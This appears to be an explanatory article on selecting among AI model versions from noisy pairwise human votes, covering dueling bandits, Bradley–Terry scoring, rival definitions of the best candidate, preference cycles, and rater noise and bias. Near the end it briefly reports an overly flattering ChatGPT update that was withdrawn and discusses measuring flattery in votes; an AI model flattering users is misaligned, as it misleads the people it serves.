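# Choosing among AI model outputs from noisy human preference votes: bandit and decision-theoretic methods

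## The decision, the votes and the basic terms

Developers of AI systems often have several versions of a system and no direct measure of which one people would rather use. A common approach is to have people vote. A person types a question, reads two answers side by side and picks the better one, and the developer (or a public leaderboard) collects many such votes and uses them to choose among the versions. The votes are noisy because people disagree with each other and sometimes click carelessly. Bandit methods, which come from statistics and machine learning, are rules for deciding which options to try next as evidence comes in. Decision theory adds rules for acting on evidence that remains uncertain.

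Suppose a developer has two versions of a chatbot, A and B, and 100 users each compare one answer from A with one from B. A gets 55 votes and B gets 45. The obvious estimate of A's chance of winning a vote is 0.55. The standard error of that estimate, which is roughly how far it tends to land from the true value by luck alone, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 45% to 65%, and B could easily be the better version. If A and B were the same program under two names, one of them would still collect 55 votes or more in about 37% of such tests. Had 400 users voted and split in the same proportion, 220 to 180, the interval would run from 50.1% to 59.9%, which only just excludes a tie.

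For a developer who began with no opinion about A's chance of winning (a uniform prior, in Bayesian terms), the 100 votes still leave a probability of about 84% that A is better. If the developer has to choose today and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, they should choose A. Thompson (1933) drew the same distinction in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*. He allowed that arguments from a few observations are open to serious objection, but saw no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide an action that cannot wait for more.

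### What the candidates are

A candidate is one of the options being compared, called an arm in bandit papers. It can be a response, a prompt template, a model or a version of a model, and the problem changes considerably depending on which it is.

The smallest-scale decision is which response to choose for a single prompt. *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studies this decision for search results. For each query, paid judges compared pairs of passages from a pool of possible answers to find the best ones, and several judges could compare the same pair. A chatbot developer usually can't collect repeated votes like this, because a user types a prompt once and votes on it once, so what is learned from one prompt has to carry over to others. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* sets the problem up this way, with the user's prompt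 as the context and a handful of generated responses as the candidates. Its preference model uses numerical descriptions of the responses, so a vote on one prompt also changes the estimates for similar responses to other prompts.

A developer may instead want to know which model should answer each kind of prompt. The best model can depend on this context, and a vote total can hide that. Suppose that 50 of the 100 votes above concerned programming questions and 50 concerned letters, and that A won 35 of the programming votes but only 20 of the letter votes. The total is still 55 to 45, but the developer would do best to send programming questions to A and letters to B, assuming the developer chose to split the votes this way before seeing the results.

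If a single version must be released to everyone, the choice depends on the mix of prompts. If programming made up only a fifth of real traffic, A's expected share of the votes would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, and B would be the version to release, even though the same votes favor A for programming prompts.

### Duels and the preference matrix

A duel is one comparison in which a person sees the outputs of two candidates and picks one. Write p(i,j) for the probability that candidate i beats candidate j in a duel. The table of these probabilities for every pair is the preference matrix. Since somebody must win, p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j), and half of the table determines the rest. Here is a made-up matrix for three candidates, in which each entry is the chance that the row beats the column:

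| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.40 | – | 0.65 |
| C | 0.27 | 0.35 | – |

The developer cannot observe the matrix directly, and estimates p(i,j) as the share of duels between i and j that i has won. The usual working assumption, stated in the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), is that every duel between a given pair is an independent draw with the same fixed probability. The closer the gap, p(i,j) − 1/2, is to zero, the more votes it takes to tell i and j apart, and at zero no finite number is enough. The survey leaves ties out of its formal treatment but notes that some methods count a tie as half a win for each candidate.

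Noise here means anything that keeps p(i,j) away from 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues separate genuine differences of opinion from mistakes, such as misreading the question or losing concentration. Better training or more careful judges can reduce the mistakes, but the differences of opinion will remain. The distinction matters when interpreting a close result, because mistakes pull the votes towards an even split. If 60% of users prefer A, but one voter in four clicks the wrong answer, A's expected share is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, the same as if every voter were careful and 55% preferred A.

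### From votes to scores

With many candidates the matrix gets large. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. By January 2024 it had collected around 240,000 votes on about 50 models. The site favoured pairs of similar strength, but an even spread would have given each pair fewer than 200 votes, about half the number needed to separate a 55–45 pair from a tie.

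The standard remedy is to assume that each candidate has a single score. In the Bradley–Terry model the chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference between two scores, s(i) and s(j):

$$p(i,j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A score difference of 0.4 gives a win probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 1/1.67, or about 0.60. Equal scores give exactly one half. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Chiang and colleagues therefore fix one model's score at zero, then choose the remaining scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible (maximum likelihood).

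The model replaces 1,225 unknown numbers with 49, and votes on one pair now give information about others. The matrix above came from scores of 0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.6 for C. Someone who knew only the results of A against B and of B against C could add the two score differences to get 1.0 and predict that A beats C with probability 0.73, without any direct duels between them. The reliability of that prediction depends on the assumption that each candidate has a single score, which real votes can violate. For the two chatbots, 55 votes to 45 gives a score difference of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so the model does not reduce the uncertainty when there is only one pair.

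### Why people compare instead of rating

Asking each user to grade one answer out of ten would seem to give more information than a vote, which shows only which of two answers is better, but people use grading scales differently. Chiang and colleagues collected votes for this reason, because they found it difficult to hold so many users to one grading standard. Yan and colleagues cite earlier work on search results in which judges compared results faster and more accurately than they graded them. They add that when every system returns good results, grades bunch together at the top, while a judge who sees two results side by side can still notice small differences.

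Search engines posed a further problem because their users click on results instead of grading them. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, point out that people tend to click on whatever is near the top of the page, relevant or not, so raw click counts are a poor measure of quality. Mixing the results of two rankings into one list and seeing which ranking's results attract more clicks reliably shows which ranking is better, but it doesn't give a reliable score for either.

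Some of the evidence for comparisons is weaker than it looks. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who judged which of two captions better fitted its image agreed with each other 95% of the time, but many of the pairs were far apart in quality. For a close pair, where A beats B 55% of the time, two randomly chosen voters will agree only about 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), even if the question is a sensible one.

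Results are mixed for automated judges, which are language models that stand in for human voters. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, reports unexpectedly large gains when a judge model saw two answers together instead of one at a time. The judge still graded each answer, so the benefit seems to have come from having something to compare against, and a developer might get some of it while still using ratings. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods once both produced the same kind of label. These results suggest that the advantage of comparisons depends on the task, but neither shows what human voters would do.

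A win rate alone also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use, no matter how many comparisons it is based on. A can beat B in 90% of duels while both give dangerous medical advice. The Chatbot Arena site has a "both are bad" button for such cases.

### Three aims

What counts as a good way to collect votes depends on what the developer is trying to do.

One aim is to lose as little as possible while learning. If the voters are real users, every poor answer in a duel is a poor answer that somebody received. Regret adds up this loss. For a duel between i and j, with * standing for the best candidate, Busa-Fekete and colleagues define it as the average of the two gaps:

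$$r = \frac{\left(p(*,i) - \tfrac12\right) + \left(p(*,j) - \tfrac12\right)}{2}.$$

In the three-candidate matrix, A is best. A duel between B and C has a regret of (0.10 + 0.23)/2 = 0.165, and a duel between A and B has a regret of 0.05. Showing A against itself has zero regret but gives no information. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, uses the sum of the two gaps instead of the average, which doubles every figure, so the definitions need checking before regret numbers from different papers are compared. The paper describes regret as the fraction of users who would have preferred the best candidate, but strictly it is the excess of that fraction over one half, since a user with two equally good answers still has to pick one.

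Another aim is to find the best candidate with a stated level of confidence, which is called best-arm identification. The developer fixes an acceptable chance of naming the wrong candidate, say 5%, and looks for a procedure that stays within it using as few duels as possible. A variant fixes the number of duels and minimises the chance of error. The quality of the answers along the way doesn't matter, so a duel between the two worst candidates counts the same as one between the two best. That suits paid judges, who lose nothing by reading a bad answer. Yan and colleagues paid nearly 36 cents per judgment, so collecting 400 votes on each of the 45 pairs among ten candidates would cost about $6,500. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) also counts the price of generating the answers. It sets the cost of each duel to the sum of its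 two models' prices and minimises the expected total.

These two aims overlap, because a developer can first identify the best candidate and then serve it for the rest of the run. If the run lasts T rounds and the search picks a wrong candidate with probability at most 1/T, the expected regret from serving a wrong candidate is at most 1, because the regret in each round is at most 1.

The remaining aim is to make one release decision. Once the votes are in, the developer must ship A, keep B or collect more evidence. The size of each possible mistake matters as much as its probability. An 84% probability that A is better may be enough for a change of prompt template that the developer can undo in an hour, but far too low for an update that would take months to reverse. Suppose A's true win probability against B is 0.55. The 100-vote test then incurs 2.5 units of regret, while serving B to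 a million users by mistake incurs 50,000. A longer test would add little regret by comparison if we ignore the users who have to wait for the better version.

### Where the methods come from

Thompson, a Yale pathologist interested in how to plan research, wrote the 1933 paper that is the usual starting point for bandit methods. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the subject its modern form. Statisticians had mostly dealt with experiments whose size and make-up were fixed in advance, and Robbins studied experiments that change as results arrive. The name "bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler faces a row of them, doesn't know which pays best, and learns about a machine only by playing it. In this version, every play returns a numerical payoff.

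In a dueling bandit problem, the learner compares two options and sees only which one wins, not a numerical payoff. Yue and Joachims introduced the name in 2009 for search engines that adjust their ranking rules continuously, and Yue and colleagues developed a version for a short list of candidates at the same time. Their standard example was a company that installs a search engine on its internal network and must pick the best of several built-in ranking methods from its employees' clicks. Yan and colleagues later applied the idea to paid human judges. For language models, Chatbot Arena began to collect votes in April 2023, and it picks pairs to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. Gharat and colleagues treat the choice of a language model for a given task as a dueling bandit problem, where the best model is the one that beats each of the others in more than half of their duels. Under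 other definitions of "best", the same votes can lead to a different choice.

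## Deciding which candidate counts as best

Suppose a developer knew the preference matrix exactly, with no sampling error left. The choice could still be unclear. In this example A beats each of the others in 51% of duels, while B beats C in 90%:

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.695 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.295 |

A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other candidate more than half the time, while B is the Borda winner because it has the highest average win rate against the others. The developer has to decide what "best" means before more votes can help identify the best candidate.

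### Five definitions

| Definition | What it picks | What it needs from the preference matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | The candidate that beats every other with probability above 1/2 | Such a candidate has to exist; a total order guarantees one |
| Copeland winner | The candidate that beats the largest number of others | Nothing, though several may tie |
| Borda winner | The candidate with the highest average probability of beating the others | Nothing, though several may tie |
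| Highest Bradley–Terry score | The candidate with the highest fitted score | The logistic formula has to hold for every pair if the scores are to predict duels correctly |
| Von Neumann winner | A lottery over candidates that wins at least half its duels against any one of them | Nothing |

A total order is a ranking in which each candidate beats all those below it. If there are no exact ties, such a ranking exists whenever the matrix satisfies weak transitivity, meaning that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k. Strong transitivity also requires i to beat k by at least the larger of i's margin over j and j's margin over k.

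The Bradley–Terry model implies strong transitivity, under which all five definitions lead to the same candidate, so they can disagree only when the model is wrong. In the example, weak transitivity holds, with the order A, B, C. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time, and it fails badly. A matrix like this could arise if C is a buggy version of B, so people who see the two side by side nearly always choose B, while A has a different style that about half of users like.

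Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if every pair duels equally often, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the candidates in Borda order. Maximum likelihood sets the scores so that each candidate's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the candidate with the most wins gets the highest score. Here the scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.62 for C. They imply that B beats A 63% of the time, but B actually loses narrowly to A.

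The result depends on every pair duelling equally often. If A meets B more than about 20 times as often as either of them meets C, A's fitted score overtakes B's, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Chatbot Arena deliberately pairs models of similar strength more often, so a score fitted to its raw votes may not follow the Borda order.

Real votes depart from the model less than this example does. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted between versions of the same model, and 1.12 times between different models from the same lab. Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard's order, which is a good argument for using Bradley–Terry scores to rank a large pool. The scores are less reliable for predicting how a new version will do against the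 one it replaces, so a developer would do better to look at direct duels between the two.

Whether to release A or B in the example depends on what C is. If C is a rival product that many users would otherwise choose, B's 90% win rate against it matters far more than A's two-point lead over B. If C is an abandoned prototype, B's record against it is irrelevant, and A is the slightly better choice. Distinguishing A's 51–49 lead over B from a tie takes about 9,600 duels, while about 50 duels for each candidate against randomly drawn opponents would separate their Borda scores.

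The definition of best also changes what regret means. If the developer takes B as the best candidate, a duel between A and itself has a regret of −0.01, because users slightly prefer A to B. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe methods for finding Copeland winners that avoid negative regret by measuring how far the chosen candidates fall short of the winner in the share of other candidates they beat.

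### How the pool changes the answer

Removing C reverses the Borda result. With only two candidates left, A averages 0.51 and B 0.49. With four candidates like C instead of one, B's average rises to 0.818 while A's stays at 0.51. On a leaderboard that ranks by average win rate, a lab could therefore improve its model's position by entering several weak models that its model beats easily.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair once, red collects 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red is the Borda winner even though three of the five like blue best. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, would make blue the winner by 3 to 2, even though nobody's preference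 between red and blue has changed.

The same example shows how voters could manipulate a Borda count. If the three who prefer blue falsely claim to like green more than red, red drops to 4 wins, green rises to 5 and blue wins with 6.

A Condorcet winner is safer in this respect because a new candidate can displace it only by beating it. This is the main argument for the Condorcet definition when a developer is deciding whether to replace the current version. A developer who prefers an average could choose the opponents deliberately, for instance by weighting each one by the number of users who would otherwise use it.

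### Cycles and lotteries

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6. Each candidate beats one other and has an average win probability of 0.5, so the Copeland, Borda and Bradley–Terry rules all produce a three-way tie.

This can happen even if every voter is consistent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people, whose rankings are red–blue–green, green–red–blue and blue–green–red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

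The von Neumann winner comes from treating the choice as a game in which two players each pick a candidate and users vote between them. A player who always picks A loses most duels to an opponent who picks C. A player who picks each candidate with probability 1/3 wins (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 of the duels against A, and the same against B or C. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every preference matrix has a lottery over candidates that wins at least half its duels against any candidate. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it.

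Deploying a lottery would mean drawing a candidate at random for each request or user. This is fairly natural for responses to a single prompt, since a language model already produces different answers with different probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when people's preferences form a cycle, a model that spreads its answers evenly represents those preferences better than one that settled on a single answer by accident during training. They also show that some existing training methods approximate this lottery.

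The case for a lottery is weaker when the candidates are whole models. The developer would have to maintain and safety-test three systems, and users might find that the chatbot's behaviour changed from day to day. In the symmetric cycle, the lottery is no better for the average user than A alone. It does ensure that a competitor can't release one of these candidates and have most users prefer it, but that matters only if a competitor is able to release one.

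The lottery can also give strange weights. If A's win rate against B rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while B's against C and C's against A stay at 0.6, the lottery picks C two-thirds of the time and A only one-sixth. A's improvement against B helps C, because B is now a poor choice and C beats A. The Borda winner is A, with an average win rate of 0.65 compared with 0.50 for C, and most developers would probably release A.

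The Copeland rule is a simpler fallback. It picks the candidate that beats the most others, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. However, it counts a 51% win as much as a 90% win, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a probability near one half can reorder the candidates. They describe one remedy, which is to count only wins above a chosen margin. The result also depends on which candidates are in the pool. If a fourth candidate joins the three-way cycle, loses to A and B and beats C, then A and B lead with two wins each, although C still beats A.

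### Do real votes contain cycles?

Gharat and colleagues checked seven sets of votes, five from Chatbot Arena and two from a similar project for generated images and videos. All seven had a Condorcet winner, which the researchers' sampling algorithm requires. Weak transitivity failed in four, including three of the five from Chatbot Arena, and strong transitivity failed in all seven.

One cycle comes from votes on questions about images. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp, beat all three, so the cycle did not affect which model came first.

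Sampling error could have produced this cycle. If three models are equally good, the result of each pairing is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of results form a cycle, so one would appear a quarter of the time. Gharat and colleagues give no vote counts for these pairs, so we can't say how likely chance is as an explanation.

In their image-generation votes on eight anonymised models, model B beat D in 52% of duels, D beat C in 52%, and C beat B in 51%, which forms a cycle. Ruling out a tie between two models takes about 2,400 votes at a 52% win rate and about 9,600 at 51%, but only about 90 at 60%. Model A, the overall winner, took at least 60% of its duels against every other model, so the evidence for a Condorcet winner is much stronger than the evidence for a cycle. In three of the seven datasets, the researchers required only one duel per pair. A pair with a single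 duel has an estimated win rate of either 0 or 1, which may explain some of the apparent failures of transitivity.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tested whether chance could explain such inconsistencies. It used 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes without ties, covering 74 pairs of models with at least 100 votes each. The test fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these votes, simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from those scores, and measured the variation in the real and simulated votes that no set of scores could explain. The real votes had more unexplained variation than nearly all the simulated sets (p = 0.008), so sampling noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

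That result doesn't establish that majority preferences form a cycle, because the matrix at the start of this section has no cycle and would also fail the test. The paper adds that mixing different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern. A developer with the vote counts could test specifically for majority cycles, using a method such as *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026).

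Cycles should be more common in larger pools, since there are more ways for one to form. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives a lower bound of 1 − (17/18)^(n/3) on the chance of at least one cycle among n responses, when n is a multiple of three. For 30 responses that is 44%. The 17/18 comes from the 1/18 chance of a cycle when three people rank three responses at random, but real voters agree more than that. There can also be a Condorcet winner even if lower-ranked responses form a cycle.

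Developers can also create cycles by combining several criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters and found cycles among language models in 51 of 57 subjects in a standard knowledge test. That total is less surprising because a subject counted if any of many combinations of three measures produced a cycle. Still, a team that ranks models by a majority of its metrics may find that no model beats all the others.

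### What a majority vote hides

A vote shows which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Showing it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units per user on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. With only these two options, leaving it out is best under all five definitions.

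Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank candidates correctly by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes. The developer needs other evidence, such as ratings of how much an answer helped or data on what users did next.

With a larger pool of candidates, the Borda rule uses a little of the missing information. A candidate's Borda score is its average percentile position across the voters' rankings. In the colour example, everyone ranked red first or second, while two people ranked blue last. The best argument for Borda is that it tends to favour options that few people strongly dislike. But a candidate's position in a ranking is a crude measure of how much the voter cares, and it depends on which other candidates are in the pool.

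Many developers use something like Borda without having chosen it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer fits a reward model to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, warns that averaging people's preferences this way can override a majority or erase an uncommon but important preference, and that data labelers can exploit it.

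Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a reward model combines votes cast for different reasons. Half of their data came from people choosing the more helpful response, and half from people choosing the less harmful one. They trained models on each half and on both together, then had them score pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness votes scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness votes and 25.1% for the model trained on both. Dropping the helpfulness votes wasn't a solution, because the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response.

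A model that estimated a range of scores for each response worked better. When responses were judged by the low end of that range, the harmful one won in 13.4% of cases, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. Penalising disagreement made sense here because disagreement often meant that an answer was both helpful and dangerous. If the disagreement is about tone or length, the same penalty could favour bland answers.

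A win rate also combines users with opposed tastes. If A beats B 55% of the time, every user might choose A in 55% of their duels, or 55% of users might always choose A and the rest always B. The preference matrix is the same in both cases. Releasing A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it gives 45% of users the version they like less every time, and the developer might do better to choose separately for each user. Asking the same people to vote twice, on different prompts, would distinguish the two cases, because about half would pick the same model both times in the first case and all of them would in the second.

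## Checking the assumptions about noise and independence

The vote counts above, such as the roughly 90 votes needed to distinguish a 60–40 preference from a tie, assume that each vote is an independent draw with the same fixed probability. Real votes can violate these assumptions in ways that multiply the number needed. If the errors all lean in one direction, collecting more votes won't correct them.

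### Random mistakes

Suppose each voter clicks the wrong answer with probability f, whichever answer they prefer. If a share p of voters prefer A, then A's expected share of the votes is

$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2f)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

At a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 0.60 appears in the votes as 0.56. The gap from one half shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.4)², or about 2.8, and the developer needs about 260 votes instead of 90. Someone who knew the flip rate could work back from 0.56 to 0.60, but the correction magnifies the sampling error by the same factor as the gap, so it doesn't reduce the number of votes needed.

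A voter who clicks at random has a flip rate of one half. If a tenth of voters do this, the overall flip rate is 5%, a true preference rate of 0.60 becomes 0.59, and the developer needs about 1.2 times as many votes.

Random mistakes never change which of two candidates has the majority as long as the flip rate is below one half. They also preserve the Borda order if the rate is the same for every pair, because each candidate's average win rate moves towards one half by the same proportion. If voters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, perhaps because the answers are long and technical, the Borda order can change while the Condorcet winner stays the same.

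Developers can reduce noise by recruiting more careful voters. Under the formula, cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% reduces the votes needed by 44%, so a developer could pay almost 1.8 times as much per vote without spending more in total. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons. Raters needed a relevant degree or work experience to judge scientific and programming answers, and every rater wrote a short reason for each choice. However, specialists may prefer different answers from ordinary users.

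### Errors that more votes don't remove

Suppose that voters favour whichever answer is on the left, adding 5 percentage points to its share. If A and B are equally good and A always appears on the left, A will win about 55% of the votes. After 10,000 votes the standard error is half a percentage point, so A's lead looks conclusive. Randomising which answer appears on the left takes almost no effort and removes the problem, because A then gains 5 points half the time and loses 5 points the other half.

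Wang and colleagues checked whether raters favoured the first answer, using a scale from −3 to 3 where negative numbers favour that answer. The average was −0.003 overall but −0.128 for the 8,857 pairs of programming answers. The programming average is about six standard errors from zero, but it is still small, at 7% of the standard deviation. The researchers add that it could have come from putting some models first more often than others.

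Randomising sides does nothing about length, because an answer's length goes with it to either side. Chatbot Arena makes a statistical adjustment for length and style, according to Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. A simple version adds a term for length to the Bradley–Terry score difference:

$$s_i - s_j + \beta\,(\ell_i - \ell_j).$$

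Suppose A's answers are 100 words longer than B's and A wins 60% of duels, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If we estimate from all the votes that 100 extra words add 0.30, the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. We can estimate the effect of length only if length varies for reasons other than quality. If A's answers were always exactly 100 words longer and there were no other candidates, we could not separate the effect of A's length from that of its quality.

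The developer also has to decide whether a preference for length is an error. Users may want the extra detail, in which case the adjustment removes some of A's real advantage. Asking A for shorter answers and rerunning the duels would help settle this, but it would require a second round of votes.

Flattery is harder to measure. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes raters whose instructions told them to judge the substance of an answer. Only 1.4% of their written reasons mentioned flattery or similar factors, and 5.9% mentioned style. This is weak evidence that flattery had no effect, since people may not notice it or may not want to admit it. Asking about it directly looks more promising. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed on 18 of 20 responses about whether the tone was flattering, though three AI judges agreed with people much less often. A developer could have people label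 flattery separately and adjust for it in the same way as length, at the cost of an extra question for each answer. (OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025, a case covered under release decisions.)

People's preferences can also depend on whether they read or hear an answer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that three AI judges agreed with people more closely on audio responses than on text. This is a reason not to treat the two formats as interchangeable, though it doesn't show which answers listeners would choose. If listeners and readers have different preferences, collecting more votes from readers won't correct the error in estimating what listeners prefer, so the developer of a voice assistant should collect votes from people who hear the answers. Similar errors can arise if people who dislike an answer leave without voting, or if tastes change over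 time. The discussion of late and missing votes covers both problems.

### How much people agree

One way to judge the noise is to have several people vote on the same pair of answers. If each prefers the first answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Going backwards, an agreement rate a corresponds to a typical split of

$$p = \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{a - 1/2}{2}}.$$

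In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. That corresponds to a split of about 67–33, which roughly 30 votes would be enough to distinguish from a tie. For replies meant to give emotional support, *HEART* (2026) reports 79.5% agreement, which corresponds to a split of 88–12. Agreement was also close to 80% on the 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025), where people could also call a tie, and this third option lowers the agreement expected by chance.

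Low agreement makes the majority vote less reliable, especially when only a few people vote on each pair. If 67% of people prefer one answer, the majority vote picks it 75% of the time with three voters and 86% with nine. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote mostly reflects which people happened to take part.

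Researchers often correct for chance agreement by reporting kappa, (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Detailed instructions may increase agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people who followed a fixed comparison procedure reached a kappa of 0.71 and gave identical labels to 70 of 100 items. However, the more closely people follow a developer's rules, the less their votes reveal about what they would have chosen themselves.

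Some very high agreement figures are calculated after discarding judgments that disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual judgments behind two datasets and found weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements more, of 0.268 and 0.389. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for their dataset, but they had collected three to five judgments per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart.

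If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three of them must match, so keeping the three that match best produces perfect agreement from pure noise. The effect is smaller on the six-point scale that Wang and colleagues used. The comparison with 0.389 is also inexact, because that figure came from differences between separate ratings. Still, a developer who wants to know how noisy the votes are should calculate agreement before filtering.

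Zhang, Wang and colleagues also asked why people disagreed. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers read samples of these pairs and linked more than 75% of the disagreements to things like the complexity of the answer, its length or a vague prompt. Length played a part in 38% in one dataset and 44% in the other. This suggests most disagreement comes from differences in taste. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it's easy to find a plausible reason for a disagreement after the fact, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the reasons (a kappa of about 0.6).

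If tastes do differ, replacing each set of votes with the majority's choice discards useful information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority choices and another on every individual vote. For pairs that most people had called a tie, the first model gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of winning on average, and the second gave 58%. The second model's predictions were also less confident on pairs where people agreed, at 67% compared with 79%. Keeping individual votes only requires more storage, but it doesn't entirely prevent overconfident predictions where opinions are divided.

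### When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong

Ties are the simplest departure from the model, which allows only wins and losses. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 comparisons a tie. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, and has suggested dropping ties as an alternative. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose that against C, A has 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, while B has 62 wins and 38 losses. Counting ties as half-wins puts B ahead by 62% to 60%, but dropping them puts A ahead by 67% to 62%.

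Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that scoring a tie as half a point each has the same expected result as tossing a coin for the winner. But the coin toss adds noise, and so does forcing undecided people to choose. In A's record against C, the variance per vote is 0.14 with half points and 0.24 if the undecided people choose at random. A developer who removed the tie button would then need about 1.7 times as many votes for the same precision.

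Random mistakes alone also break the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that without misclicks, A would beat B in 80% of duels and B would beat C in 80%. The model then gives A a 94% chance of beating C. If 20% of votes are flipped at random, the observed win rates fall to 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 76% for A over C. Scores fitted to the two 68% results would predict that A beats C in 82% of duels, rather than 76%.

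The same example helps to explain why, as noted earlier, a change in how often candidates meet can change their fitted scores. Write σ for the logistic function, n(i,j) for the number of duels between i and j, and p̂(i,j) for the share that i won. Since the fit matches each candidate's predicted wins to its actual wins, every candidate i satisfies

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\left[\hat p_{ij} - \sigma(s_i - s_j)\right] = 0.$$

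If the model is right, the true scores make every bracket zero apart from sampling error, and the number of duels for each pair affects only the precision. If it is wrong, no scores can make all the brackets zero, so the fitted scores are a compromise, influenced more by pairs with more duels. In the example, the predicted chance that A beats C is 82% if nearly all duels are between neighbours (A with B, and B with C), but 79% if all three pairs duel equally often, with the same voters.

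Matching is far from even in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the top two companies on Chatbot Arena received 19.2% and 20.4% of all its data, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Errors in the statistical model would therefore affect some AI models' scores more than others, though the uneven split alone doesn't show that the fitted scores are biased.

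A developer can test the model by comparing its predictions with the direct results for each pair. If the scores predict that one candidate will beat another in 60% of duels and it wins only 52% of 400, the result is 3.3 standard errors below the prediction. Among 1,225 pairs, one or two would miss by that much through luck. Many more misses of that size would suggest that the model is wrong, as the earlier tests for cycles and other inconsistencies did.

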